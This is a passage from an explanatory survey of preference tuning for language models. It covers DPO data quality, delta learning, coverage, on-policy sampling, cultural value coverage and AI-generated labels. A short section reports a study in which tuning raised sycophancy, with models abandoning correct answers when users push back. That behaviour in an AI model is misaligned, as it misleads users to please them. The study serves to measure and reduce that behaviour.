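Here π<sub>w</sub> and π<sub>l</sub> are how often a response appears among the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt, respectively. If the two sets are identical, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the model learns nothing, so the sets must differ. But making bad rejected responses even worse soon stops helping. If gibberish almost never appears among the chosen responses, its ratio is already close to zero, and adding more gibberish to the rejected ones barely changes the result.

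When β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, π<sub>l</sub> and π<sub>ref</sub> cancel, and the best possible model reproduces the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that a tuned model is unlikely to be much better than the chosen responses it was trained on.

That conclusion is too strong, because developers usually set β between 0.03 and 0.1. Such a small β turns a slight difference between chosen and rejected responses into a strong tendency in the model, as with the cheerful opening line earlier. The tuned model can therefore be better than the average chosen response, even if good responses are only somewhat more common among the chosen than the rejected ones.

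Pan and colleagues also consider DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the model being tuned keeps generating new rejected ones. If β is small, every pair has about the same weight. Lowering the probability of the model's own responses then has no net effect on average, because its probabilities must add up to one, so training is roughly imitation of the chosen responses. In their experiment, this kind of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and plain imitation 35.8.

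### Separating quality from the gap

For their main experiments, Pan and colleagues used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt. They then tuned Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that had not yet gone through preference tuning. On UltraFeedback prompts, with the worst response as the rejected one, improving the chosen response from "low" to "best" raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5. With the best response as the chosen one, replacing a "high" rejected response with the worst raised the score only from 33.6 to 36.5.

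The first change also widened the gap, so the researchers built further datasets to separate the two effects:

| What changed | What stayed about the same | Gain on AlpacaEval 2.0 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Better chosen responses | A large gap (about 3.5) | 8.7 |
| Better chosen responses | A small gap (about 1.4) | 7.1 |
| Gap widened from 1.9 to 3.5 | Chosen responses | 1.4 |
| Gap widened from 1.3 to 4.5 | Chosen responses | 0.8 |

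This is good evidence that the quality of the chosen responses mattered more in these data. Improving those responses helped less on tests of knowledge, math and following precise instructions, adding 0.7 to 3.1 points.

*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed removing pairs with weak chosen responses. Before each pass through the data, the model being tuned writes its own response to every prompt. The method drops a pair if a reward model scores this response above the chosen one. The rationale is that promoting a poor chosen response takes probability away from all the better ones, whereas suppressing a good rejected response does little harm because the model can produce many other good ones.

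Filtering improved DPO on data of mixed quality. Poor responses also hurt DPO more than they hurt reinforcement learning with a reward model. But the tuned language models had at most 2.8 billion parameters and are now very old.

### Learning from weak pairs

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can improve by learning from pairs in which neither response is better than its own. They call the difference in quality between the two responses the delta. In a simple test, they treated responses with more bold section headings as better. The untuned model, Llama 3.2 3B, wrote 5.9 headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4, but DPO on pairs in which three headings were preferred to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered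 the number to 1.1.

They then applied the idea to general training. A small model wrote the chosen responses and an even smaller one wrote the rejected ones, with no judge checking which was better. The table shows average scores on 11 tests after tuning Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which scored 57.2 at the start:

| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
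| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own data | Various, mostly stronger models | 63.0 |

The Qwen 3B data did as well as Tülu 3's own data, for which GPT-4o's judgments alone cost about $10,000. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) reports that imitating weak data cut Tülu's accuracy on grade-school math problems from 76.0% to 46.4%, while DPO raised it to 81.5%.

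Geng and colleagues proved a version of this result for a simple classifier. Training a student on one teacher's labels makes it more like that teacher, including the teacher's mistakes. If the student instead moves toward the better of two teachers and away from the worse one, it still moves toward the correct classifier overall. The teachers' remaining mistakes are usually unrelated to the student's, so they do little harm if training stops early enough.

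### Do these results conflict?

Both teams tuned the same model, so the difference in their results comes from the data and tests. They agree that the compared responses must differ in quality and that widening the gap eventually stops helping. Geng and colleagues compared 21 datasets made from pairs of Qwen models and found that the benefit leveled off once the average gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. Pan and colleagues measured gaps in reward-model points, which can't be converted to that scale, so even their "small" gaps may have been large enough to give the full benefit.

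The teams also agree that very weak chosen responses limit the gains. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, improving the chosen responses helped until they were about as good as the model's own, and then the benefit of further improvement quickly shrank. UltraFeedback dates from 2023, so many of Pan and colleagues' low-quality chosen responses may have been below that level.

Whether weak chosen responses help or hurt depends on the source of the rejected responses. When the rejected responses come from the model being tuned, DPO resembles imitation, and weak chosen responses teach the model bad habits. In delta learning, the rejected responses come from a weaker model, so each pair shows a direction for improvement. The filter from Morimura and colleagues would remove many of these useful pairs because it considers only the chosen response.

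Studies disagree about how much it helps to improve the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues found large gains on AlpacaEval, while Geng and colleagues found that the gains soon faded on their broader set of tests. High quality alone is not enough, since tuning Tülu to prefer Qwen 72B's responses over those of the 32B or 14B model made Tülu worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO lowered the probability of both responses, which is especially harmful when both are better than the model's own.

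### Easy pairs or hard ones?

A pair is easy if one response is clearly better and hard if the two are close. Easy pairs have fewer wrong labels, but hard pairs may teach finer distinctions. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, derive the ideal source of rejected responses when the chosen ones come from the reference model:

$$\pi_l(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

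Here π\* is the model the developer wants. The rejected responses should contain more of what the reference model does too often, whether or not they look very bad. The formula is hard to use directly because the developer doesn't have π\* yet, but it explains why neither the largest nor the smallest gap is always best.

A common rule is to generate several responses and pair the best with the worst. According to Pan and colleagues, *RS-DPO* (2024) found that pairing the best with a random other response worked about as well. In their own UltraFeedback experiment, pairing the best with the worst scored highest on four of five tests, though mostly by small margins. Best-worst pairing is a reasonable default if the best response is good.

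*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that, for reasoning models, a wider gap between the two models writing the responses barely changed math scores but improved science and coding scores, although all the training problems were in math. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in reasoning quality worked about as well as training on all 16,500. The most reliable criterion for choosing pairs was whether each reasoning step followed from the one before.

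Whether the final answer was correct mattered surprisingly little. Pairs with a correct chosen answer and a wrong rejected one raised math accuracy from about 71.1% to 73.0%, and pairs with two wrong answers raised it to 71.9%. Accuracy also rose when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one was correct. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the training signal comes from the quality of the reasoning, but some of the gain could also come from a general effect of tuning that doesn't depend on the labels.

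Model size is an imperfect substitute for checking the responses. Choosing the larger model's response matched GPT-4o's choice in 80.5% of Geng and colleagues' pairs. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) tested this rule against known answers, and it was right for only about 66% of the reasoning pairs that could be checked this way. In another test, training a stronger model to prefer a 7B search model's responses to those of the 3B version made the stronger model slightly worse.

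### Comparing whole datasets

Early evidence that the choice of dataset matters includes *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which Pan and colleagues cite among studies finding DPO more sensitive to data quality than reinforcement learning. More recently, the Allen Institute for AI published a detailed comparison in *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on its open language models. All the versions below start from the same 7B model:

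| Preference data | Average on nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Data from the previous model, Olmo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer models write the responses and GPT-4.1 judges them | 55.4 |
| The same, with weaker models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response always rejected | 57.4 |
| Delta learning only (Qwen3 32B over 0.6B) | 57.6 |
| Delta learning and GPT-4.1 judgments | 60.4 |

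Using better response models and a better judge did not improve results at first, probably because nearly all the responses were good and the pairs had too little contrast. Adding bad responses helped. Combining both kinds of data worked best, though about two-thirds of its 2.8-point lead over delta learning alone came from one reasoning test, BIG-Bench Hard.

In a separate experiment, training a reasoning model to imitate Qwen3 32B's responses lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5. Using DPO to train it to prefer those same responses to Qwen3 0.6B's raised the score to 72.9. This suggests that contrast between responses helps, but it doesn't show that the model can learn from weak responses, because Qwen3 32B itself scored 83.2.

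More data did not always help. Scores on AlpacaEval and a logic test rose up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then leveled off or fell, while scores on a math competition kept improving. Adding more coding prompts lowered coding scores. The team therefore treated dataset size as a setting to tune.

A dataset that works well for one kind of model can also fail with another. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) used Olmo 3's reasoning pairs to tune a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Accuracy fell at first, though the same recipe had not lowered it in an ordinary model. Turning off the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the parts fixed the problem.

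### Other differences between the responses

DPO learns from every consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses, including those the developer didn't intend. For example, larger models tend to write more, so the Olmo 3 team limited the length difference within its chat pairs to 100 tokens.

Sycophancy is harder to filter out. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% after Olmo 3's DPO stage. It reached 35% after training on only the delta-learning pairs, and fell to 0.6% after training on those pairs reversed.

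The data contained no obvious examples of this behavior. But Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses, gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio between their rates explained 76% of the variation in the tuned model's rate. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs had little effect, which suggests the signal was spread thinly across the dataset. Developers should therefore compare how the two models behave before pairing their responses, since checking individual pairs may reveal nothing.

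### Images and speech

The image and speech experiments described earlier didn't vary quality and contrast separately, but some of their results resemble delta learning. For example, DPO on Pick-a-Pic improved SDXL, even though *Diffusion-RPO* found that training SDXL to imitate the chosen pictures made it worse.

For speech, excellent chosen responses and a wide quality gap did not guarantee good results. Li and colleagues' generator of laughs and coughs did far worse after DPO when the chosen responses were real recordings than when the pairs were made from its own outputs. Real recordings differ from synthetic speech in many ways besides quality, so we can't conclude that the gap was too wide.

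## What happens when the data leave out some answers, people or languages?

Coverage is how fully a preference dataset includes the responses, prompts, people and languages that matter for the tuned model. More data of the same kind doesn't improve it. For example, if both replies in every pair for the message "I'm struggling with a loss" are secular, a thousand more annotators won't show who would have preferred a religious one. The message comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which presents the Community Alignment dataset.

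| Coverage of | What the data should include | A dataset with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | The answers people want, and the bad ones the model might give | PRISM has responses from 21 models, but few that express traditional values |
| Prompts | The requests users will make | HelpSteer3-Preference leaves out medical and legal advice |
| People | The groups who will use the model | HH-RLHF relies on US crowdworkers |
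| Languages | The languages they will use | SpeechJudge has only Chinese and English |

A dataset that covers one kind of variety well can still leave out another. HelpSteer3-Preference has annotators from 77 countries and regions and prompts in 14 languages, but that range doesn't help a reward model judge an answer about drug doses.

### The coverage ratio

For responses, coverage has an exact definition. Let μ(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the source of the data produces response *y* to prompt *x*, and let π(*y* | *x*) be the probability under the model the developer wants, called the target policy. The coverage ratio is the largest value of one divided by the other:

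$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

If the target model should give an answer 20% of the time and the source gives it 1% of the time, the ratio for that answer is 20. A low *C* means good coverage. If the source never gives the answer, *C* is infinite.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses this ratio to compare DPO with reinforcement learning from a reward model. Both start from the same preference pairs. DPO is offline, so it uses only those pairs, while reinforcement learning is online and also samples responses from the current model during training. The reward model scores these new samples, so people don't have to label them.

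The researchers assume that the reference model wrote the responses in the data, and prove that the two methods need different coverage. DPO needs global coverage, in which the ratio stays below some limit for every possible model, however strange. The source must then have a reasonable chance of producing every response. Reinforcement learning needs only local coverage, in which the limit applies to models that stay fairly close to the reference model. Up to a constant factor, the tuned model falls short of the ideal one by at most:

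$$\text{DPO: } C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \text{Reinforcement learning: } C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

Here ε is the average squared error of the learned scores on responses like those in the data. The local ratio is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model writes A and B about half the time each and C one time in a million, so no preference pair includes C. People prefer A to B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1, and β is 1.

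| Model | A | B | C | Average DPO loss | *D*<sub>KL</sub> from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 50% | 0.0001% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Ideal | 73% | 27% | Almost 0% | 0.58 | 0.1 |
| Faulty | 36.5% | 13.5% | 50% | 0.58 | 6.3 |

The faulty model writes C half the time, and C could be gibberish. Its DPO loss is as low as the ideal model's, because the loss depends only on how much A's probability has grown relative to B's. DPO won't necessarily produce the faulty model, but the preference pairs don't rule it out.

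In reinforcement learning, the faulty model would write C in half of its samples and receive a large penalty for drifting from the reference model. But C is also missing from the reward model's training data, and if the reward model gave C an enormous score, the penalty wouldn't be enough to offset it. Song and colleagues therefore assume that the reward model's scores stay within a fixed range, as developers usually ensure.

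Their proof also covers a case that should be easier for DPO, in which the scores it learns for A and B are almost exactly right. If both scores are too low by 0.02 and β is 0.1, the probabilities of A and B are multiplied by *e*<sup>−0.2</sup>, or about 0.82, and 18% of the model's responses can become C.

Real models generalize between similar responses, which can help or hurt. In one simulation by Song and colleagues, 100 responses shared a small set of features, and the preference pairs covered only 50 of the responses. DPO still made the best response more likely, although no pair contained it. In another simulation, the responses shared no features, and DPO made the missing ones more likely on average, although there was no evidence that they were good.

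These simulations show that DPO can change the probability of a response that isn't in the data, although Pan and colleagues state a theorem that it doesn't. The theorem's practical point still holds, because no label directly rewards a good answer that the data leave out.

Song and colleagues also add the missing penalty to DPO. Their method, HyPO, samples unlabeled responses from the current model and uses them to limit its drift from the reference model. On summarization, it raised the win rate of a small model from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the drift by 29%. HyPO still did worse than full reinforcement learning, so coverage may not explain the whole difference. They suggest that a separate reward model may also generalize better.

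### Fresh responses from the current model

On-policy data can do more than limit drift if someone labels the new responses. As the model improves, it produces more of the answers the developer wants, so each round of comparisons covers the target better than the last. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove this for a simplified model. In their result, *C* is a related measure of the untuned model's coverage, *R* is how far the target can be from that model, and *e* is the error that remains after training. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the number of pairs needed is:

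$$\text{Fixed data: } \frac{C}{e^2} \qquad\qquad \text{On-policy data: } \max\Big(\frac{R^2}{e^2},\; C\ln\frac{R}{e}\Big)$$

With *C* = 10,000, *R* = 5 and *e* = 0.1, the formulas give 1,000,000 pairs for fixed data and about 39,000 for on-policy data. The on-policy formula still contains *C* because the first round depends on what the untuned model writes. Fresh sampling therefore speeds up learning only about answers the model already gives some of the time.

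The researchers tested this on summarization with a small, old language model. The fixed dataset contained the responses from the first on-policy round, so the comparison isolates the effect of generating new responses. Training repeatedly on the fixed data stopped helping early and then made the model worse, while five rounds of fresh responses gave much better results. In a test on general chat, three passes over fixed data raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 32.0% to 41.3%, and three on-policy rounds raised it to 45.4%. Reward models supplied the labels in both tests, whereas human annotators would add a wait for labels in each round.

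On-policy data aren't always better, as Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice...?* They compared a model's own responses with fixed ones from UltraFeedback, using the same preference model to label both. These are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length:

| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
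| One round, fixed data | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| One round, on-policy data | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Two rounds, both fixed | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Two rounds, fixed then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |

Llama 3, which had already gone through preference tuning, gained more from its own responses than from the fixed data from the start. Zephyr, which had only learned to imitate examples, gained more from the fixed data at first, but in the second round it gained four times as much from its own responses. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied responses and later needs good ones. This fits the theory, since a weak model rarely writes the answers it needs to learn. Phi-2 changed too little to show which data were better, and all three models are now old.

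If the model is weak, it makes sense to start with varied responses from other models, then switch to its own. Kim and colleagues give a mathematical argument that mixing the two could work even faster, but they didn't test this on a language model.

### Do models offer the answers people want?

Sampling from more models won't help if nearly all of them give the same kind of answer. To find out whether they do, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for a wedding toast or a productivity tip, and chose among four responses. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote all four. One was its default answer, and the researchers selected the other three to express a value, its opposite and a balance between them.

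For most prompts, the values came from two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey:

- Traditional values emphasize religion, family and authority, while secular-rational values emphasize reason and social change.
- Survival values emphasize economic and physical security, while self-expression values emphasize individual autonomy and diversity.

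The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 on its dimension and averaged each person's scores. These averages varied widely within each country but were similar across the five countries, perhaps because the prompts were ordinary. They then had 21 models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to compare each answer with the balanced response. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side.

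The models' scores matched only 41% of people's preference scores. A person counted as a match if they scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. The other 59% don't necessarily dislike the models' answers, since participants chose Llama's default answer 61% of the time in the US and 35% in India, compared with 25% expected by chance. The main analysis excludes these choices because the default usually expressed the same values as one of the other options, which gave those values an extra chance of being chosen.

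Excluding these choices is reasonable but leaves little data per person. A typical US participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, and if 61% of their choices were excluded, only five or six would count. Even someone choosing at random could then end up far from the middle, so some of the variation between people is probably noise. The evidence that models give similar answers is stronger, because the researchers repeated the test 20 times for each model.

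### Asking for four responses at once

Developers usually sample each response independently. If a model has a 4% chance of giving a traditional answer to any prompt, four responses have a 15% chance of including at least one, and reaching 60% would take 23 responses. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, raising the temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, didn't reliably produce more varied values.

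To solve this, they have one model write all four responses together and instruct it to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely in the same set. Although the instruction doesn't mention traditional or survival values, the share of sets on the survey prompts with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented response rose from 30% to 53%.

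The team then tested whether more varied responses help models learn these preferences. They took prompts from PRISM and compared three sets of responses: independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and Llama responses written four at a time. A GPT-4o judge picked the response in each set that best expressed a given value. The table shows how often the judge found Llama-3.1-8B's responses more traditional after training than before, where 50% means no change:

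| Method | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, four at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples in the prompt | 49.0% | 51.1% | 52.5% |
| Imitating the chosen responses | 49.5% | 56.3% | 69.6% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 51.2% | 58.3% | 82.7% |

The first column shows why coverage matters. If none of the four responses is more traditional than the rest, the judge has to pick one arbitrarily, and the model can't learn anything from that choice. Using 21 models helped a little, but giving one model a better instruction helped much more. The results were similar for the other three values and for a larger model, with one exception. When the smaller model learned survival values from examples in its prompt, the responses written together worked worse than those from 21 models (42.8% against 49.4%).

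The same judge chose the training labels and scored the results. This suits the main question of whether training can pick up a consistently labeled preference. It is weaker evidence about what people would notice, because the judge matched the researchers' own labels only 85.8% of the time on the first dimension and 78.3% on the second. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that two dimensions don't capture all human values, so the method may help less with other differences in taste.

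### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Annotators picked the best of four responses at each of two to four turns in a conversation. In the first turn, Llama generated three responses together and one default response, and in later turns it generated all four together. About 66% of the comparisons are not in English, and 44% include the annotator's explanation of the choice. At least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same responses. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM.

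The dataset still has gaps. One model wrote all the responses, so they provide little training data on how other models write. The researchers also excluded politics, health and human rights from the prompts they generated, although annotators could raise such subjects in their own. The instructions were in English, so all annotators needed to know some. People over 55 often had trouble with the software and needed help by video call. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. The team recruited again from underrepresented groups and released a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but couldn't balance it by education.

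### Other languages

Developers who lack data in a language can translate English pairs or train on English and hope that the preferences carry over. Translated responses may differ from those the model would write in that language. Some of the 21 models in Zhang and colleagues' study gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi than in English. Llama 3.1 8B's introductions to a paper on Wikipedia emphasized inclusivity and civic engagement in English, but free access and saving time in Hindi. Translated English pairs would miss such differences, though the study didn't measure how much that harms a tuned model.

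The results of multilingual tuning depend partly on which model wrote the responses. *CroCo* (2026) describes a cross-lingual preference tuning method that trains a model on its own responses. EuroLLM-9B came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings with this method, but when it was tuned on responses from aya-3B, it gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing. *CroCo* attributes the difference to the data being on-policy rather than to its quality, but aya-3B is a smaller model, so weaker responses may have contributed.

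Adding languages can even make a reward model worse, as happened with HelpSteer3-Preference, though its English and multilingual parts also came from different vendors.

### Narrow groups of annotators

A reward model can be less accurate for people whose judgments weren't in its training data. The drop in accuracy was small for InstructGPT, but all its annotators came through the same hiring channels.

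Verhoeven and colleagues found a larger problem in the English part of Community Alignment, where their reward models did much worse on pairs from annotators with at most a secondary education when those pairs were left out of training. These annotators didn't differ from the others in English proficiency or choice of topics. But almost all of them came from the second round of recruitment, so something else about that round could explain the result.

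This is evidence that leaving a group out makes a reward model less accurate for that group. It is plausible that a model tuned with the reward model would also serve these users worse, but this evidence doesn't show that. To test it, researchers would need to tune one model with the group's data and another without, then ask members of the group to compare the two.

### Old image generators and few speech languages

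The coverage ratio also applies to pictures and videos from old generators. If a new generator's typical picture almost never appears in the data, the labels are of little use for improving that generator. A reward model trained on old data may also prioritize the wrong flaws. For example, it may detect extra fingers but miss a misspelled sign. Liu and colleagues raised this concern about earlier video datasets, and HPDv3 added pictures from newer generators.

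Training SDXL to imitate the old pictures in Pick-a-Pic made it worse, but training it on Pick-a-Pic with DPO made it better. These results don't show whether learning from the contrast between old pictures would help a current generator. A fair test would tune one copy of a current generator on old pictures and another on new ones, with the same number of pairs and the same annotators.

For speech, the concern about languages is plausible but less well tested. SpeechJudge covers Chinese and English, and SpeechCritic covers Japanese and Spanish versions of English lines. Rhythm, pitch and pauses differ between languages, so a reward model trained on Chinese and English might penalize normal speech in Yoruba or Finnish. Wrong words are probably easier to handle, since a speech recognizer can detect many of them in any language it transcribes accurately. Before using such a reward model in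 a new language, a developer could have native speakers compare a few hundred pairs and check how often its choices match theirs.

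## When can AI labels replace human ones?

An AI label is a preference judgment made by a model instead of a person. AI labels work best when the material given to the model contains the information needed for the judgment, such as whether a response follows the instructions. They are less reliable when the choice depends on taste, how a voice sounds or what happens when someone uses a product.

### How a model labels a pair

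The developer gives an AI judge the prompt, the responses and a set of instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reprints an influential set from MT-Bench. Under those instructions, the judge must consider qualities such as accuracy, depth and creativity, explain its comparison, and then choose response A, response B or a tie. It must also ignore the order and length of the responses.

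An AI judge's verdict can depend on which response it sees first, even when it is told to ignore the order. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges, and even MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger ones, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two responses swapped places. Developers therefore run each comparison in both orders. If the verdicts conflict, they can record a tie or drop the pair. If the judge gives probabilities, they can average the two results, so a response rated 80% likely to be better when shown first and 60% when shown second gets 70%.

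A judge can also score each response instead of choosing between them. In either format, developers can repeat the judgment and average the results, which reduces randomness but doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes every time.

### UltraFeedback

*UltraFeedback*, which supplied the data for several experiments described earlier, is the best-known early dataset of AI labels. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The team gave it a written standard for each score and had it explain each rating. The roughly one million scores convert to 340,025 preference pairs.

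GPT-4 also gave each answer an overall score without seeing the other three answers. A reward model trained partly on these overall scores predicted people's choices in WebGPT 62.0% of the time, compared with 65.2% for one trained on the four separate scores. Either the separate questions or the chance to compare answers could explain the difference.

Three students judged 400 pairs, with ties allowed, to check GPT-4's judgments. GPT-4 agreed with a single student 59.7% of the time, while two students agreed with each other about 56% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the students' majority vote 68.6% of the time.

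Similar averages can hide large errors, though. On the 266 pairs with a clear human majority, people chose the team's models 64.3% of the time and GPT-4 chose them 67.3%. But on one of the three sets of prompts, people chose them 46.3% of the time and GPT-4 61.0%. On another, people chose them 68.1% of the time and GPT-4 57.1%. GPT-4 overrated the models on the first set and underrated them on the second, so the errors nearly canceled out in the average.

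UltraFeedback's judge and its 17 models are long out of date. Olmo 3 used newer models with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and got its best results by adding preference pairs that need no judge. Other projects have put people back into the process.

### A few human labels to guide many AI ones

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and used a small set of human-checked pairs to decide which labels to trust. The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds:

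1. People check a small set of pairs, and AI judges label a larger one.
2. A reward model learns from the AI labels, and the team tests it on the human ones.
3. For each human-checked pair, the team retrieves similar unchecked pairs. It takes eight if the reward model chose wrongly, and fewer the more confident the model was in a correct choice.
4. AI judges label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their instructions. The team combines repeated verdicts from several models.

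The team retrieves four similar pairs if the reward model gave the right response a 60% chance of winning, but only one if it gave a 90% chance. Most of the new labels are therefore for the kinds of pairs on which the reward model is weak.

The second stage needs no human annotators. The reward model checks the existing label on each remaining pair, and AI judges decide the cases where its prediction differs from the label. The team also trained a second reward model only on human-checked pairs and used it as another filter. After this filtering, 26 million pairs remained.

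An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the filtered preference pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8. Filtering mattered more than the amount of data. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs brought no improvement, while about 290,000 filtered pairs were enough to beat the earlier model.

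To measure how much the people contributed, Liu and colleagues repeated the first round with different kinds of filtering. AI judges alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be due to chance, and human checking raised it by 2.3. Adding human-checked examples to the AI judges' instructions added 0.9 points.

A further test complicates the case for human labels, because most of their benefit came from annotators working with tools. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had an AI-written guideline for each pair, and 3.2 points when they could use search engines and AI assistants as well. The AI judges in these tests are from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones might need less help.

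Another mixed approach is routing, in which a trained predictor assigns each pair to a person or a model. Miranda and colleagues studied this using MultiPref. A simpler version is to divide the pairs by difficulty. The VA-Judger team used AI labels for the easy pairs and human labels for the hard ones.

Human judgments can also guide an AI judge during tuning. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) collects people's preferences between two responses to a prompt, and their notes on what private information each response leaked. One version of the method shows the judge these notes when it scores a new response to the same prompt. The other trains a reward model on the notes to score responses to prompts nobody has annotated.

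### Posters labeled by three models

Lai and colleagues used no human labels to build their 70,000 training pairs of posters. They generated more than 800,000 film posters and many other designs, then used automatic filters to select about 308,000 candidate pairs. Three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.5V) judged each pair in both orders, which gave six verdicts. The researchers kept a pair if at least five verdicts agreed.

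Four human experts then checked a sample of 1,000 pairs. A label counted as correct if at least three experts agreed with it, and as wrong if at least three disagreed.

| Rule for keeping a pair | Pairs | Correct | Wrong | Experts divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six verdicts agree | 20,000 | 87.2% | 4.6% | 8.2% |
| At least five agree, and any other is a tie | 33,000 | 85.0% | 5.8% | 9.2% |
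| At least five agree | 70,000 | 78.6% | 10.7% | 10.7% |

These figures imply that about 15% of the labels in the last 37,000 pairs are wrong, but those pairs were still useful. When the team combined its poster pairs with 100,000 human-labeled pairs from HPDv3, using all 70,000 poster pairs instead of the cleaner 33,000 raised accuracy from 80.8% to 83.9% on posters from unfamiliar generators.

The same experiments strongly support using AI labels where human data are missing. A reward model trained only on the HPDv3 pairs, which have human labels but show other kinds of pictures, was right on 57.0% of posters from unfamiliar generators, while one trained only on the AI-labeled posters was right on 83.0%.

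But the 78.6% overstates how well the three models judge posters in general, because they had already discarded more than three-quarters of the candidate pairs. The discarded pairs probably include many that differ in small details or divide opinion. The accuracy of individual judges also depended on the order of the images. On a test of high-quality posters, GPT-5 was right 89.8% of the time when the better poster came first and 75.9% when it came second. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 95.2% and 28.8%. When Lai and colleagues asked models to pick the best of eight similar posters, the models struggled, and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to choose the first one if it was good enough.

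### Judges that don't listen

Early audio models were poor judges of subtle differences in sound. *AudioJudge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o-Audio could tell if two pronunciations of a word matched and which of two people spoke faster. With basic instructions, the model was right 46.0% of the time on pronunciation and 46.9% on speed, no better than guessing, while people were right 69.5% and 77.8% of the time. Joining the clips into one recording and adding four worked examples raised the model's accuracy to 66.5% on pronunciation and 55.3% on speed.

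Newer audio models can still be misled by written descriptions of what they hear. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six audio models base their verdicts on the sound. In one test, each judge heard an actor express one of eight emotions and also received a written description of the clip that named the wrong emotion. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 47% with the audio alone to 10% with the wrong label, and GPT-Audio's fell from 29% to 0%. When the label named the wrong language instead, the four judges that could recognize languages by ear ignored it. The judges thus relied on the label mainly when they couldn't check it by ear, which is when a developer would most want to supply one.

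Park and colleagues also had the judges compare the naturalness of two recordings joined into one file, and tested each pair in both orders. The pairs were fairly easy, since human ratings of the two recordings differed by at least one point on a five-point scale.

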